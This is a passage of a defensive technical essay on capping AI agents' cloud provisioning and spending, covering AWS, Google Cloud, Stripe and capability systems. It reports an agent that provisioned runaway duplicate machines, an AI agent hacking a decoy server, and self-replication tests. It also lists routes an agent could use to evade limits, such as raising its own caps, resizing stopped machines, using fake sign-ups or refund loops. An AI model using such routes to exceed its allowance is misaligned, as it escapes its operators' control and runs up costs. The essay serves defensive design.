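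The operator could have avoided the problem by creating one small server and giving the agent a login to it, with no AWS key. The agent could then have used only that server's capacity, and the operator would have risked little more than the server's monthly price. After the incident, the operator proposed a compromise in which a smaller agent would have a restricted AWS key and a scanning limit of 100 megabits per second. Kelly notes that nobody has shown that this happened. A restricted key could have prevented the duplicates, but a scanning limit would not have affected the number of machines.

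For agents that need to create servers, a spend cap on the whole account or project would cover machines, load balancers and traffic together. Unlike a budget alert, which only notifies someone, a spend cap stops further use or charges. AWS has begun releasing a spend cap to a limited number of customers. The customer sets a monthly pre-tax limit for a project, and AWS pauses the project and stops its resources when usage reaches that limit. The lowest limit allowed is $20 or AWS's estimate of the project's likely spending, whichever is higher.

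A $20 limit would have suited the DN42 task well. It is less clear how many machines the agent could have started before the limit took effect, because AWS's guide doesn't give the time between usage and a pause. The guide does mention usage "that was not charged", which suggests that AWS may not bill for some of the usage past the limit. If so, the limit could protect the customer's bill even when resources keep running for a while after it is reached.

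AWS also offers optional controls that can block new resources about seven days before a project would reach its limit, pause idle ones about five days before and pause the most expensive ones about four days before. These intervals suit spending that grows over weeks, but the agent in the earlier calculation, whose total cost after t hours is $10t², would reach a $500 limit in about seven hours.

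Stopping a project can also do damage. When AWS pauses an expensive custom model that a customer runs on reserved capacity, it deletes the model's weights, and the customer has to train the model again. If the customer takes no action for 90 days after AWS pauses a whole project, AWS permanently deletes the project's data. A company therefore has good reason to keep an agent's experiments in a separate project from anything it needs to keep.

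### A stolen key and no machines

In July 2026 InfoQ reported a much larger charge that involved no new machines. A three-person agency that normally paid AWS $10 to $15 a month was billed $14,000 for a single day. Thieves had taken access keys from one of its virtual machines and used them to call Claude models through Amazon Bedrock, an AWS service that sells access to AI models.

The agency had been using the keys to experiment with a chatbot. It planned to use Haiku, one of the cheaper Claude models, and expected to pay less than $100. But the keys gave full access to Bedrock, where every model has been available by default since AWS removed a setting in 2025.

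A vCPU quota of zero would have made no difference to the thieves, because Bedrock charges for each use and customers can call it without creating a machine. The effective resource boundary is a poor guide to cost for Bedrock, since an agent or thief could spend thousands of dollars while provisioning almost nothing. But a finished model call leaves nothing running, so the last term of the exposure formula falls to roughly zero once the owner cancels the key.

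The remaining factors are the rate of spending and the delay before a limit acts. The thieves spent about $583 an hour on average. Restricting the keys to Haiku would have lowered the price of each call, and a limit on calls or tokens per minute would have capped the rate. Igor Zhdanko, a solutions architect quoted by InfoQ, argues that access to AI models makes stolen keys more dangerous because a thief can run up thousands of dollars in charges almost at once, without first having to set up machines, as they would to profit from ordinary cloud resources.

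The theft shows how quickly charges can build up on a metered service, but it is weak evidence of how agents behave. Thieves ran up the bill, not the agency's chatbot. An agent with the same keys could have spent money just as quickly, for example by starting many helpers that all called an expensive model.

Metered spending can also go unnoticed for much longer. Amazon spent $1.8 million on Claude for coding tasks without anyone noticing for nearly five months, according to Udinmwen (2026), in *Amazon's AI agents racked up huge bills while executives try to explain*. That is about $12,000 a day, somewhat less than the thieves spent. A day of spending like that cost the agency more than 900 times its usual monthly bill, but a company of Amazon's size can easily miss it, so large companies can't rely on noticing an unusual bill to detect a problem.

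Kelly describes tools that meter model calls more closely. One of them, Helicone, can limit spending over a period as short as 60 seconds. It would suit an agent that makes all its model calls through Helicone, but it wouldn't have counted the machines that the DN42 agent created through calls to AWS. It wouldn't have stopped the Bedrock thieves either, since they could use the stolen keys to send requests straight to AWS.

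### Why budget alerts come late and logs come early

An AWS budget alert lags behind an agent's spending because AWS must first measure how long each machine runs, calculate the charge and add it to the account's billing data. AWS updates this data at least once a day. It updates the information in AWS Budgets, the service that compares the total with the customer's threshold, up to three times a day, usually 8 to 12 hours apart. AWS warns that a customer may go well past the threshold before the notification arrives. Someone still has to read the notification, find the machines and stop them.

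Snowflake's *Cost management* (2025) announced that customers of the company's data platform could switch to hourly budget updates, which cost more because they use more computing.

A request can be logged before its cost is known. AWS's CloudTrail records requests to the cloud API, including requests to start a machine. According to AWS's *Working with CloudTrail log files*, logs arrive an average of about five minutes after a request, but AWS doesn't guarantee this. InfoQ recommends setting up alerts for three operations before giving an agent its first credential: `RunInstances`, which starts machines, `CreateStack`, which creates a CloudFormation stack, and `InvokeModel`, which calls a model on Bedrock.

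The table shows what these delays would cost for two agents that each spend $5,760 in a day. The first adds machines steadily, as in the earlier calculation. The second starts all its machines at once and spends a constant $240 an hour.

| Time until everything stops | Agent that keeps adding machines | Agent that starts them all at once |
|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | $0.07 | $20 |
| 15 minutes | $0.63 | $60 |
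| 1 hour | $10 | $240 |
| 8 hours | $640 | $1,920 |
| 12 hours | $1,440 | $2,880 |
| 24 hours | $5,760 | $5,760 |

Even a late budget alert can save money. If the DN42 agent's costs grew with the square of time, a shutdown after 12 hours would have avoided three quarters of the bill, or about $4,900. Kelly points out that the public record doesn't show whether the operator had set up any alerts, so the incident isn't evidence that AWS Budgets failed. The case against relying on it is based on AWS's published update times.

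A company can also have Budgets act automatically, for instance by applying a policy that denies permission to create more resources. This avoids waiting for an engineer to respond, but the existing machines keep running. If AWS applies the policy after eight hours to the agent that keeps adding machines, those already running cost $160 an hour, or $3,840 over the next day. Budgets can also stop machines, but an Auto Scaling group restarts or replaces any that belong to it unless a second action removes the permissions the group relies on.

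AWS sends an alert about actual spending only once per budget period, when spending first reaches the threshold. If ordinary work triggers a monthly alert on the 5th, an agent that starts overspending on the 20th won't trigger it again. AWS can also send alerts based on forecasts, but it needs about five weeks of usage data to make a forecast, so these alerts won't work in an account that a company has just opened for an agent.

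Billing estimates can also be wrong. *An AWS billing bug sent users estimated charges* (Dina, 2026) reports that a pricing error in July 2026 led AWS to email customers estimated charges of up to $2.5 trillion. One customer with $0.19 in charges got an estimate of $2.5 billion. A company that automatically shuts down systems based on such estimates could stop healthy ones.

Logs also have drawbacks. CloudTrail delivers only the event types the customer has chosen to record, so a careless setting can leave out the ones that matter. An alert on every new machine works well for an agent that should never create any, but if an agent normally starts dozens a day, engineers will probably begin to ignore the alerts. The company would then need a program that reads the log, counts the running machines and raises an alarm when the total is too high.

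### How well agents can provision

These calculations assume that an agent can get the machines it requests. In the 2025 experiments by Yang and colleagues, one agent wrote templates for Terraform, a tool that builds infrastructure from a written description. It matched the command-line agent's perfect record at creating virtual machines and needed two steps on average, one to write the template and one to apply it. An agent that wrote Python programs succeeded about two thirds of the time.

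The agents were worse at managing machines that already existed. The Terraform agent succeeded in a third of its attempts to change them and in 40% of tasks such as looking up their status or disks. Yang and colleagues attribute the failed changes to the model's limited context, which could not hold the full record of existing resources. An agent that loses track of what it has created might well create it again. The duplicates in the DN42 incident fit that pattern, although the reports don't establish why the agent kept redeploying its template.

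RepliBench, a benchmark the UK's AI Security Institute published in 2025, tested whether agents could copy themselves onto new computers. The models could start machines from cloud providers, but they struggled to pass the identity checks some providers require and to set up copies that would keep running. The identity checks don't protect a company that gives an agent a credential for the company's account, because that account is already open.

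Some newer evidence comes from intrusions. The AI-assisted intruder whom Brucato and Clark described got a large machine for AI training after AWS had run out of the intruder's first choice. *AWS Caught an AI Agent Running a 94-Step Hack in 12.7 Minutes* (Faisal, 2026) describes observations that AWS published in December 2026 of an AI agent that broke into a decoy server. The decoy offered fake tools, one of which returned cloud credentials. The agent identified that tool within 348 milliseconds of reading the tool descriptions and had tested the credentials within ten seconds. It then carried out 94 actions in 12.7 minutes without a syntax error, including setting up scheduled jobs and mapping storage and user accounts.

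The decoy suggests that a current agent can take about one action every eight seconds, though it didn't test provisioning. At that pace, the example agent could make 28 requests for an m5.2xlarge in under four minutes and fill its whole boundary of 224 vCPUs. The first CloudTrail log would arrive, on average, about a minute later, when the agent would already have every machine its quotas allow. The machines would have cost less than a dollar by then, so an engineer who responded quickly could keep the bill very small.

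## Matching quotas to credentials

Suppose the company decides that its agent needs at most 64 vCPUs at once, enough for eight m5.2xlarge machines. At present the agent can provision 224 across two accounts, and engineers start their own machines under the same quotas. To bring the agent down to 64 without restricting the engineers, the company needs a limit that passes four tests:

1. It counts everything the agent's credentials can create. A quota of 64 vCPUs in Frankfurt fails this test if the agent can also start machines in Ireland.
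2. It counts nobody else's use. A quota that engineers share fails, because their machines and the agent's use up the same 64 vCPUs.
3. It acts before the resource exists. A budget alert fails, because AWS usually sends it hours after the machines have started.
4. The agent can't raise it. A quota fails if the agent's role can request an increase and the provider approves it.

A limit that also counts the engineers' machines may block an engineer's work, but it still caps the agent. A limit that misses a region is worse, because the agent can keep provisioning there and its total has no cap. A limit that the agent can raise works only if the agent doesn't raise it. According to Albertson, Neha Rungta of AWS told the company's annual conference, "An agent should pick its plan, but definitely not its permissions." An agent shouldn't pick its own quotas either.

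### An account for each agent

The company can narrow the credential's permissions until one quota limits all the computing it can provision. On AWS, it would open a new account for the agent and create the agent's role there. A service control policy would allow only the Frankfurt region and the few services the task needs, which rules out hosted sandboxes and other sources of computing with their own quotas, and another rule would deny Spot machines. The company would ask AWS to raise the account's quota for standard machines from the default of 5 vCPUs to 64.

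The agent must also be unable to get into other accounts. To take on a role in another account, the agent needs permission to make the switch, and the other role has to trust the agent's role or account. The company can therefore block the switch from either side. A service control policy on the agent's account is the safer choice, because an engineer in another account can't undo it by writing a careless trust rule.

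The company also has to keep the agent away from deployment pipelines and stray access keys that reach its main account.

If the company closes all these routes, the quota of 64 vCPUs caps all the agent's machines combined. The separate account also makes incidents easier to handle. Everything in it belongs to the agent, so an engineer can shut it all down without first working out who started which machine.

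The AWS setup is weakest on the test about raising the limit. The company can deny the agent every operation that requests an increase, but AWS also raises quotas automatically based on usage, and all the usage in this account is the agent's. An agent that keeps 64 vCPUs busy for months might therefore get a higher quota. On Google Cloud, the company would give the agent its own project, with a manually set quota and no permission to create other projects.

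#### Shared services

Most useful agents need something from outside their own account, such as test data, container images or a server with the company's software packages. Letting the agent read these doesn't weaken the limit, but letting it write to a shared storage bucket does, because the files take up space that doesn't count toward the agent's own quotas. Permission to submit jobs to a shared cluster is worse, because it also gives the agent computing power.

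The company could copy the test data into the agent's account, but the copy would cost money and go out of date. It could also let the agent use the shared cluster and put a separate limit on the agent's jobs there. The company would then have to add the two limits together to find the agent's total limit.

#### Forty agents, forty accounts

AWS doesn't charge for an account itself, but someone has to maintain it. With 40 agents and ten relevant quotas in each account, the company would have 400 values to check. Scripts can do most of this work, but an error in a script would affect every account.

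Even with a sound limit of 64 vCPUs each, the 40 agents could together provision 2,560, which would cost $128 an hour at 5 cents per vCPU-hour. If most agents use 8 vCPUs and only occasionally need 64, the company has allowed far more than it expects to pay for. Each AWS vCPU quota applies within a single account, so none of them caps the agents' combined total.

Many agents also exist only for one task. A company could keep a pool of ten accounts and lend one to each agent as it starts, which would limit the group to ten agents and 640 vCPUs at a time. Between tasks, a clean-up program would have to remove every machine, disk, timer and key. If it missed a timer, the next agent might find half its quota already used.

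#### Namespaces

Kubernetes makes this arrangement much cheaper, because an administrator can create a namespace in seconds and set its quota directly. This one would suit the example agent:

```yaml
apiVersion: v1
kind: ResourceQuota
metadata:
  name: agent-limit
  namespace: agent-7
spec:
  hard:
    limits.cpu: "64"
    limits.memory: 256Gi
    requests.storage: 500Gi
    pods: "50"
    services.loadbalancers: "0"
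```

Kubernetes checks the quota when it receives a request for a pod and refuses any pod that would take the total over 64 CPUs. It also refuses any pod without stated limits, so the agent can't avoid the count by leaving them out. The last line matters because a record in a namespace can make the cluster request a load balancer from the cloud provider, which a CPU quota doesn't count.

Some clusters also have controllers that create a cloud database whenever a user adds a certain kind of record. The administrator can cap the number of those records or deny the agent permission to add them. The agent's pods must also have no access to the cloud role of the machine they run on. With those precautions, the namespace passes all four tests for the resources in its quota, provided the agent can't edit the quota or create namespaces.

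### A limit inside the payment

An agent that buys services from many companies can't have one account that covers them all, so the limit has to be attached to the agent's credential. Stripe Projects, a tool from the payments company Stripe, does this with a spending limit.

Cloudflare (2026), a company that hosts websites and applications, describes how the tool works. The user logs in to Stripe on the command line and asks a coding agent to build something. The agent looks through a catalogue of services and requests one. Stripe confirms the user's identity to the provider, which creates an account if the user doesn't have one and returns a credential for the agent. For a paid service, Stripe also sends the provider a payment token, so the agent never sees the card number. By default, the agent can spend at most $100 a month at any one provider.

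In *Stripe Projects adds new agent integrations, more providers, and custom developer controls*, Banna announced 16 more providers, bringing the total to 49. At $100 a month per provider, an agent can spend up to $4,900 a month if the user sets no global cap. The 16 additions raised that maximum by $1,600, from $3,300, without the user changing a setting.

A user can set a global cap with one command, such as `stripe projects billing update --limit 50` for $50 a month. According to Stripe's *projects billing*, a limit for a single provider takes precedence over the global one. If someone sets a global cap of $50 and then allows one provider $200, total spending may therefore exceed $50.

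#### Plans and overages

The limit works best for charges with a known price. Lahtinen (2026), in *Your agent can now provision Prisma Postgres through Stripe*, explains that Prisma, which sells hosted databases, checks a plan's price against the token's limit before an upgrade. Its paid plans cost $10, $49 and $129 a month. With the default limit of $100, an agent could upgrade to the $49 plan, but Prisma would reject an upgrade to the $129 plan and change nothing.

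Prisma charges for any use beyond what a paid plan includes. The subscription and these charges count toward the same cap, so an agent on the $49 plan would have $51 left for overages in a full month.

Lahtinen writes that the total can't exceed the amount the user set, but doesn't describe what happens to a busy database when the $51 runs out. The token can block a payment, but only Prisma can stop the queries. If Prisma stops them at once, the cap limits use as well as cost. If it lets them continue and fails to collect the money, the user's bill stays within the cap, but the agent has used more than the cap was meant to allow.

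Deleting the database doesn't end the subscription. Prisma will keep charging for the plan until the agent or the user downgrades it.

#### Free services and existing accounts

A payment limit doesn't restrict free resources. Stripe asks for a payment method only before the first paid plan, so an agent can collect free services without a token. Prisma's free plan includes 200,000 operations and 2 GiB-months of storage per billing cycle and doesn't allow overages. An agent could still get a fair amount of capacity without paying by signing up for free plans at many providers.

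Opening several free accounts at one provider should be harder. Prisma links each account to the email address of the user's Stripe business account, which Stripe has already verified. The agent can't get four free plans through Stripe Projects by inventing four names, although it might still sign up on a provider's website.

Providers differ in what they do when the user already has an account. Prisma links the account but creates a new workspace for Stripe Projects and leaves the existing ones alone. Cloudflare asks the user to approve access, and the tool can then provision resources in the existing account. That account may already have a payment method and paid services. Before approving the link, the user should find out whether the agent's credential could add charges there that don't go through the token.

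Colleagues can also end up sharing one limit. If two people on the same Stripe account add Prisma, Prisma puts them in the same workspace, where all the databases share one plan. A developer's queries could then use up money meant for the agent. To pass the test about other people's use, the company would need to give the agent its own Stripe account.

The agent may be able to raise its own limit. A person has to enter the card details through Stripe's website, but the command that changes the limit belongs to the same tool the agent uses to buy services. Stripe's manual doesn't mention a separate approval for it. A company that relies on the limit should check whether the agent can change it before giving the agent the tool, and block the command if it can.

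#### What $100 buys

Even a perfect spending limit doesn't cap how many machines an agent can run at once. At 5 cents per vCPU per hour, $100 pays for 2,000 vCPU-hours. An agent could spend that on fewer than 3 vCPUs running for a month or on 2,000 vCPUs running for an hour. The spending limit restricts quantity multiplied by time, while the effective resource boundary is a quantity at a single moment. A provider's quota would still be needed to prevent the agent from running 2,000 vCPUs at once.

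The distinction matters if a burst could use up a shared quota, overload another system or give an attacker many machines for an hour. It hardly matters if the company cares only about cost, which may well be the case.

### Older systems that ration allocation

Some operating systems attach a quantity limit to the right to create things. They use capabilities, which are unforgeable references that both identify a resource and give the right to use it. A program without a capability for a resource can't use it, no matter which user runs the program.

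KeyKOS, which began as an operating system for IBM mainframes in the 1970s, gave out storage through space banks. To get a page of storage, a program needed a capability to a bank, and each bank could have a limit. A program could create smaller banks from its own and give them to other programs, but storage from those banks also counted toward the original bank's limit. When a bank was destroyed, the system took back all the storage allocated from it. KeyKOS rationed processor time in a similar way, through objects called meters.

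A program with a bank of 1,000 pages might create a smaller bank of 300 pages for one helper and another of 500 for a second. However many banks the helpers then created, the three programs together could never have more than 1,000 pages. An AWS credential doesn't cap the total this way, because an agent that switches to a role in another account gets that account's quota in addition to its original account's.

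Under this design, a program that asked a service to build something normally sent a space bank with the request, and the service took the storage from that bank. The resource containers that Banga and colleagues later proposed for web servers were similar in that the account for the work accompanied the request. The cloud equivalent would be a CloudFormation stack that could start machines only from an allowance the agent sent with the template.

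seL4, a small operating-system kernel that researchers have mathematically proved correct, applies the principle to its own memory. When it starts, it gives all the free memory to the first program as "untyped" capabilities. To create a thread or another kernel object, a program has to convert part of its untyped memory into that object. A program with 64 MiB can give 16 MiB to a helper and keep 48, but it can't create an object for which it has no room. If it later revokes the helper's 16 MiB, the kernel deletes everything the helper made from it.

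Both systems pass all four tests for the resources they ration this way. The limit covers every route because there is no other way to get memory. The program can't raise the limit without receiving another capability from a holder with memory to spare.

A cloud version would be a credential for up to 64 vCPUs, which an agent could divide among its helpers but not increase. AWS, Google Cloud and Azure don't offer one for virtual machines. To do so, they would have to track each allowance through every service that can start a machine, including services that act under their own roles. This is easier in KeyKOS and seL4 because one small kernel controls all the memory on a single computer. Stripe's payment token is closer to the idea than a cloud role is, but it limits dollars and relies on each provider to stop the use.

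### Spend caps at Google Cloud

A provider can enforce a money limit more directly than Stripe can, because the provider controls the service as well as the bill. Google Cloud's *Manage spend cap budgets* describes a cap that pauses a service when its estimated cost for the month exceeds a chosen amount. Google Cloud estimates the cost from list prices because that is faster than calculating the actual bill. A customer with large discounts may therefore reach the cap before spending that much.

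Each cap covers one service in one project. Only four services are eligible: the Gemini API and the Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform (formerly Vertex AI), which provide AI models, and Cloud Run and Cloud Run functions, which run customers' code. An agent that can use all four services in five projects would need 20 caps, which at $100 each would allow $2,000 a month. Virtual machines aren't eligible for caps, so the agent could still start them in every project.

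The caps fail the test of acting in advance. Google Cloud warns that enforcement isn't instantaneous, charges customers for anything they spend before the cap takes effect, and suggests setting the cap slightly below the real limit. Requests already in progress run to completion. The cap also doesn't pause persistent resources such as storage, so they continue to cost money after the service stops accepting new requests.

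Because the cap resets each month, an agent with a $100 cap can also spend $100 on 31 May and another $100 on 1 June. If the company might take a few days to notice a problem, it should plan for twice the monthly cap.

To keep the agent from lifting the cap, the company has to withhold the permission to configure spend caps on both the project and the billing account. It should also prevent the agent from moving the project to another billing account, because the move deletes all the project's caps and lifts any that are in force.

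People can weaken the cap too. If an administrator lifts it on the 10th to let urgent work continue, it won't apply again that month unless the administrator also increases the amount. An agent that was overspending on the 10th could then keep overspending on that service for three more weeks.

The cap is still a good safeguard for an agent that mostly calls Gemini models from its own project, because it needs no custom software and stops new calls without waiting for a person to respond. It doesn't help when an agent's main expense is virtual machines.

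### What AWS previewed in December 2026

AWS previewed three controls for agents at its annual conference. The published descriptions don't include any count of the machines an agent has provisioned, so the vCPU quotas still apply to whole accounts and regions.

*AWS 強化雲端資安 讓 AI Agent 擁有獨立身分憑證* (林, 2026) describes an AWS preview feature that gives each agent its own identity. AWS compares a running program with a template and then issues it a short-lived credential. One form of the credential lasts at most an hour, and another lasts 12 hours by default. The feature works with AWS's managed Kubernetes service and its platform for hosting agents.

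Separate identities would show which of three agents started a machine, which a shared role can't do. Any limit on one agent's use needs this information, but the identities don't limit use themselves, so three agents in one account can still fill its quota between them. KBY Technologies similarly notes that an agent under a broad role can do whatever the role allows, regardless of the label on its identity.

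Amazon Bedrock Gateway can limit spending, but only on AI models. A company can set a dollar limit for each user, group or role, and once it is reached, the gateway blocks requests before they reach a model. Each response shows how much money remains, and AWS logs every change to a limit. If the agent has its own role and can't change the limit, this passes every test except the one about counting everything. It might have prevented most of the $14,000 in charges that thieves ran up on Claude models in a day, if they couldn't have bypassed the gateway. It wouldn't have stopped the DN42 agent from creating any of its machines. The gateway is in preview and so far available only to selected customers.

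Greenlight, the third preview, checks whether an agent's actions follow a company's rules. It relies on automated reasoning, which uses logic to prove whether a statement always holds (Wheatley, 2026, *AWS greenlights autonomous AI agents to take control*). AWS has used the technique on its own systems for over a decade. A language model drafts rules from the company's documents, and the team approves them (Pogorelec, 2026, *AWS Greenlight uses math to stop AI agents from breaking company rules*). A gateway or sandbox outside the agent's control then checks each tool call and blocks any that break the rules. By default, the agent can use only the tools the team has allowed.

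Greenlight comes closer than an ordinary AWS policy to limiting the number of launches. Its rules can depend on what has already happened in a task, according to the analyst Frank Dickson in CBINEWS's *AWS推出Greenlight* (2026). A company might therefore be able to write a rule that blocks launches after the eighth.

Such a rule would count launches within a task, not machines. An agent that started eight machines in one task might be able to start eight more in the next. It could also create an Auto Scaling group with a single tool call and let the group launch the machines. Dickson notes that the proofs assume tools correctly report what they did, and that AWS checks only the gateway the company names. AWS's documentation warns that this check doesn't rule out the agent reaching another gateway.

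Greenlight could still be useful in front of a system that accurately counts the machines an agent starts. Greenlight could restrict the agent to one tool for starting machines, and that tool could keep the count.

### A broker that keeps the count

A broker is a program that holds the cloud credential and forwards an agent's requests. The credential proxies that companies already use can hide a key and filter requests, and a company could extend one to keep a running total for each agent. For the example agent, the broker would do the following whenever it received a request to start machines:

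```
size = number of machines × vCPUs in each
lock the agent's record
if used + reserved + size > 64:
    unlock the record and refuse the request
otherwise:
    reserved = reserved + size
    unlock the record and forward the request
```

The lock prevents two requests from using the same unused quota. If the agent has 56 vCPUs and simultaneously sends two requests for one m5.2xlarge machine each, a broker without a lock might find room for 8 more vCPUs both times and approve both, for a total of 72. With the lock, the broker reserves quota for one request before it checks the other.

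When AWS confirms that a machine has started, the broker moves its vCPUs from "reserved" to "used". If AWS rejects the request, the broker releases them. If the reply is lost, the machine may or may not exist, so the broker should keep the reservation until it has checked AWS's list of running machines. It can also attach an identifier to each request so that AWS recognises a repeat and doesn't start a second machine.

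#### What it has to count

The broker has to check requests to resize and restart machines as well as requests to launch new ones. An agent could launch 32 t3.micro machines, which have 64 vCPUs in total, and then stop them all. AWS lets a customer change the type of a stopped machine, so the agent could change all 32 to m5.2xlarge and restart them. It would then have 256 vCPUs without having launched any more machines.

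Auto Scaling groups need a different rule, since they add machines without going through the broker. The broker can reserve enough vCPUs for a group's maximum size when the agent creates the group. A group of up to four m5.2xlarge machines would count as 32 of the agent's 64 vCPUs, even while only one machine was running. The broker would have to treat any request to raise the maximum, or to change the machine type, as a request for more vCPUs.

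Templates and timers are harder because the broker would have to work out everything they might create. Most companies should probably refuse them at first and later allow specific templates of known size. The broker should also refuse to attach a role that can start machines.

The company also has to decide what happens when the broker fails. If agents can then send requests directly, the limit disappears, as happened in Amazon's training system when the component that capped pods returned an error. Refusing all new machines keeps the limit but makes every agent depend on the broker. Deletions should have another path so that agents can still clean up.

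#### Compared with separate accounts

A broker can cap each agent and the whole group at once, which separate accounts can't do. With 40 agents, the company could allow each one 64 vCPUs but limit their total to 512. Any agent could then use its full allowance, but no more than eight could do so at the same time.

With a broker, agents and engineers can also share one account, which avoids copying data and managing 40 sets of quotas. But the account's own quota then has to be large enough for everyone. If it is 512 vCPUs and engineers are using 200, AWS will refuse requests that would take the agents above 312, even if the broker has approved them.

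The main disadvantage is that the company has to write and maintain the broker. AWS enforces its quotas however a machine is started, while a broker counts only machines started in ways its developers anticipated. If AWS adds a new way to start machines, a broker that allows requests it doesn't recognise won't count those machines. A broker that refuses unfamiliar requests is safer but will sometimes block a harmless operation.

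The broker also has to identify the agent behind each request. If two agents can use each other's names, one can use up the other's allowance. A broker might be able to use AWS's new agent identities to tell agents apart.

A cautious company could combine the two designs by putting all its agents in one separate account with a quota of 512 vCPUs and using a broker to divide that quota among them. If the broker has a bug, one agent may take too much from the others, but the group still can't exceed the quota or affect the engineers.

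### When a cap stops useful work

A serious objection to hard caps is that they can also stop an agent that is doing its job. An agent may have to add servers because a shop's website is busy, and a refusal could cost the shop more in lost sales than the servers would.

An aligned limit is less disruptive than a shared quota. If the agent reaches 64 vCPUs in its own account, it can't start a ninth machine, but its eight machines keep running and the engineers can keep working. Refusing new machines also does much less harm than pausing a project, which can interrupt work that was going well.

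The company could prevent many of the problems by basing the quota on the most the agent has legitimately used, with an allowance for how the agent works. For example, many teams update a service by starting a complete second set of machines and switching over when it is ready, so the service briefly needs twice its usual capacity. With a quota of 64 vCPUs, the agent can do this only for a service that normally uses 32 or fewer.

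Past records can show how often a proposed cap would have blocked requests. Before teams accept a rule change in Greenlight, they can see which recorded calls it would have blocked. A company with a broker could similarly test a cap of 64 against last month's requests.

A deployment that fails halfway can be worse than one that never starts, because an agent that needs ten machines and gets eight may leave a service that doesn't work but still costs money. The agent could ask the broker to reserve all ten at the start. If there wasn't room, the broker would refuse the whole deployment, and the agent could ask a person for more before changing anything.

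The company needs a quick way for a person to raise the limit temporarily in an emergency, say to 128 vCPUs until midnight. If changing a cap is slow or awkward, people will switch it off. After someone lifts a Google Cloud spend cap, for example, services may take up to an hour to recover, and the cap usually stays off until the end of the month.

Some agents should have a higher limit. Raising the example agent's cap from 64 to 128 vCPUs adds at most $38.40 to the cost of an overnight runaway, at 5 cents per vCPU-hour for 12 hours. That is a small cost if the agent runs a shop that could lose thousands of dollars in an evening. Even a cap of 640 vCPUs would be much safer than none, because the company would know the most it could lose and could decide how quickly someone needs to respond.

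The table applies the four tests to each design.

| Design | Counts everything the credential can create? | Counts nobody else's use? | Acts before the resource exists? | Safe from increases by the agent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate AWS account, one region | Yes for standard machines, if the company blocks Spot, other computing services and every way out | Yes | Yes | Mostly; AWS may raise the quota as the agent's usage grows |
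| Separate Kubernetes namespace | Yes for the resources in its quota, if the agent has no way out | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the agent can't edit quotas or create namespaces |
| Stripe Projects | No; it counts payments and misses free services | Only with a separate Stripe account | Yes for plans; unclear for overages | Unclear; the agent's own tool includes the command |
| KeyKOS and seL4 | Yes for the resources they ration | Yes | Yes | Yes |
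| Google Cloud spend cap | No; one service in one project, and no virtual machines | Only if the agent has its own project | No | Yes, if the agent has no control over billing |
| AWS agent identities | Sets no limit | – | – | – |
| Amazon Bedrock Gateway | No; model spending only | Yes, if the agent has its own role | Yes | Yes, if the agent can't change the amount |
| AWS Greenlight | No published count of machines | – | Checks each call in advance | Yes; the agent can't change the rules |
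| Counting broker | Yes for the requests it understands, if the agent has no other credential | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the agent can't change the records |

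## Checking new resources before an agent may use them

Suppose the company has limited its agent to 64 vCPUs, and the agent requests one m5.2xlarge. The limit allows the request, because the machine uses only 8 vCPUs. But if the machine has an administrator role attached, the agent can use that role to delete every database in the account. The limit can't prevent this, because it applies only to the number of vCPUs.

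In September 2026 Zhu and Wang proposed a second check to close this gap. The company would still approve the order, but the agent couldn't use the new resource until a separate program had worked out what powers came with it. They apply this check to machines, credentials, accounts, hosted services and new agents.

### Three orders that a money budget allows

In the first example, a task is allowed to spend $20 on one isolated machine that can only read data. The price is correct, the payment goes through and the provider confirms delivery, but the machine comes with an administrator credential and can act on outside networks. A money budget doesn't detect this extra access because the machine costs $20 with or without it.

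The remaining transaction records may not show whether a new machine is safe to use. Zhu and Wang prove that if a harmless machine and one with dangerous powers can have identical transaction records, no rule based only on those records can judge both correctly, because it must either accept both or refuse both. To tell them apart, someone has to inspect the delivered machine or get the provider to guarantee a limit on what it can do.

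Google Cloud attaches a project's default service account to every virtual machine that a user creates with its command-line tool or web console, unless the user chooses otherwise. If that account has the Editor role, a command that doesn't specify a service account can create a machine with broad permissions in the project.

In the second example, an agent signs up under four names and gets four free workers where the rules allow one. Even a budget of zero would not prevent this.

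In the third example, an agent has a budget of $20 and may hold one credential. It buys a credential for $20 and gets a refund, but the credential keeps working. The refund brings the budget back to $20, so the agent buys a second credential. Its net spending never exceeds $20, but it now has two working credentials.

These examples are strong evidence against relying on a money budget alone, but weaker evidence for an entirely new system. AWS's limits on role passing could stop the first, and a counting broker could stop the other two if it counted each owner's working credentials and workers. Zhu and Wang accept that such controls work and would use the controls' decisions as evidence, but they want one check that also covers services whose providers offer no equivalent.

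### From order to use in six stages

One design puts a broker between the agent and the cloud provider. For example, the agent might want one m5.2xlarge instance in Frankfurt to run tests, with a role that can only read the test data.

1. **Propose.** The agent describes the machine, its purpose and the role it expects. The broker checks that the agent's current authorisation covers such an order and records it under a fixed key.
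2. **Reserve.** The broker sets aside whatever the order will use up, such as money or 8 of the agent's 64 vCPUs.
3. **Dispatch.** The broker saves the order and then sends it to AWS, using the same key for any retry.
4. **Quarantine.** AWS creates the machine, but the agent can't reach it. The broker keeps any credentials that come with it.
5. **Resolve.** The broker asks AWS what it actually created, including the machine's role, network access and storage. If it can't establish something that matters, it assumes the worst that the provider's evidence allows, or leaves the machine in quarantine.
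6. **Activate.** The broker checks the machine's real powers against the company's rules, together with everything else the agent already has. If they pass, the agent gets a reference to the machine that works only through the broker.

If the machine has an administrator's role, it fails the last check and stays in quarantine. If the machine passes, the broker still checks each later protected action, because someone may have changed its role since activation.

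Quarantining a virtual machine takes some care because a new machine normally starts as soon as it is created. If the agent supplied a start-up script, the script could use the role before the broker had inspected anything. The company would have to leave out the agent's software at first and keep the machine on a closed network. Zhu and Wang suggest creating the machine in a disabled state, cutting off its network routes, or putting access behind a gateway.

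Services built for agents may skip this check. Stripe Projects, for example, copies the credentials for new services into a plain-text file on the user's computer, where a coding agent can normally read them.

A quarantined machine still uses quota and costs money, so it counts toward the agent's effective resource boundary even if the agent never gets to use it. Eight rejected m5.2xlarge machines would fill the agent's allowance of 64 vCPUs until someone deleted them. The check therefore has to work alongside a limit on quantity, which the broker can apply at the reserve stage.

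### Rules for everything the agent holds

At activation, the broker applies a set of rules that Zhu and Wang call an acquisition envelope. These rules define which combinations of resources an agent may hold at the same time. A company might allow at most one active worker, or it might let the agent read sensitive data or publish externally, but not hold both powers at once. A list of approved powers can't express the second rule, because both powers would be on the list.

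Every rule in the envelope must be downward closed. If a rule permits a collection of resources, it must also permit what is left after someone removes a resource or narrows its powers. "At most one worker" meets this condition, but "the agent must have a backup server whenever it has a database" does not. If the backup server fails, the remaining database breaks the rule even though the agent has gained nothing.

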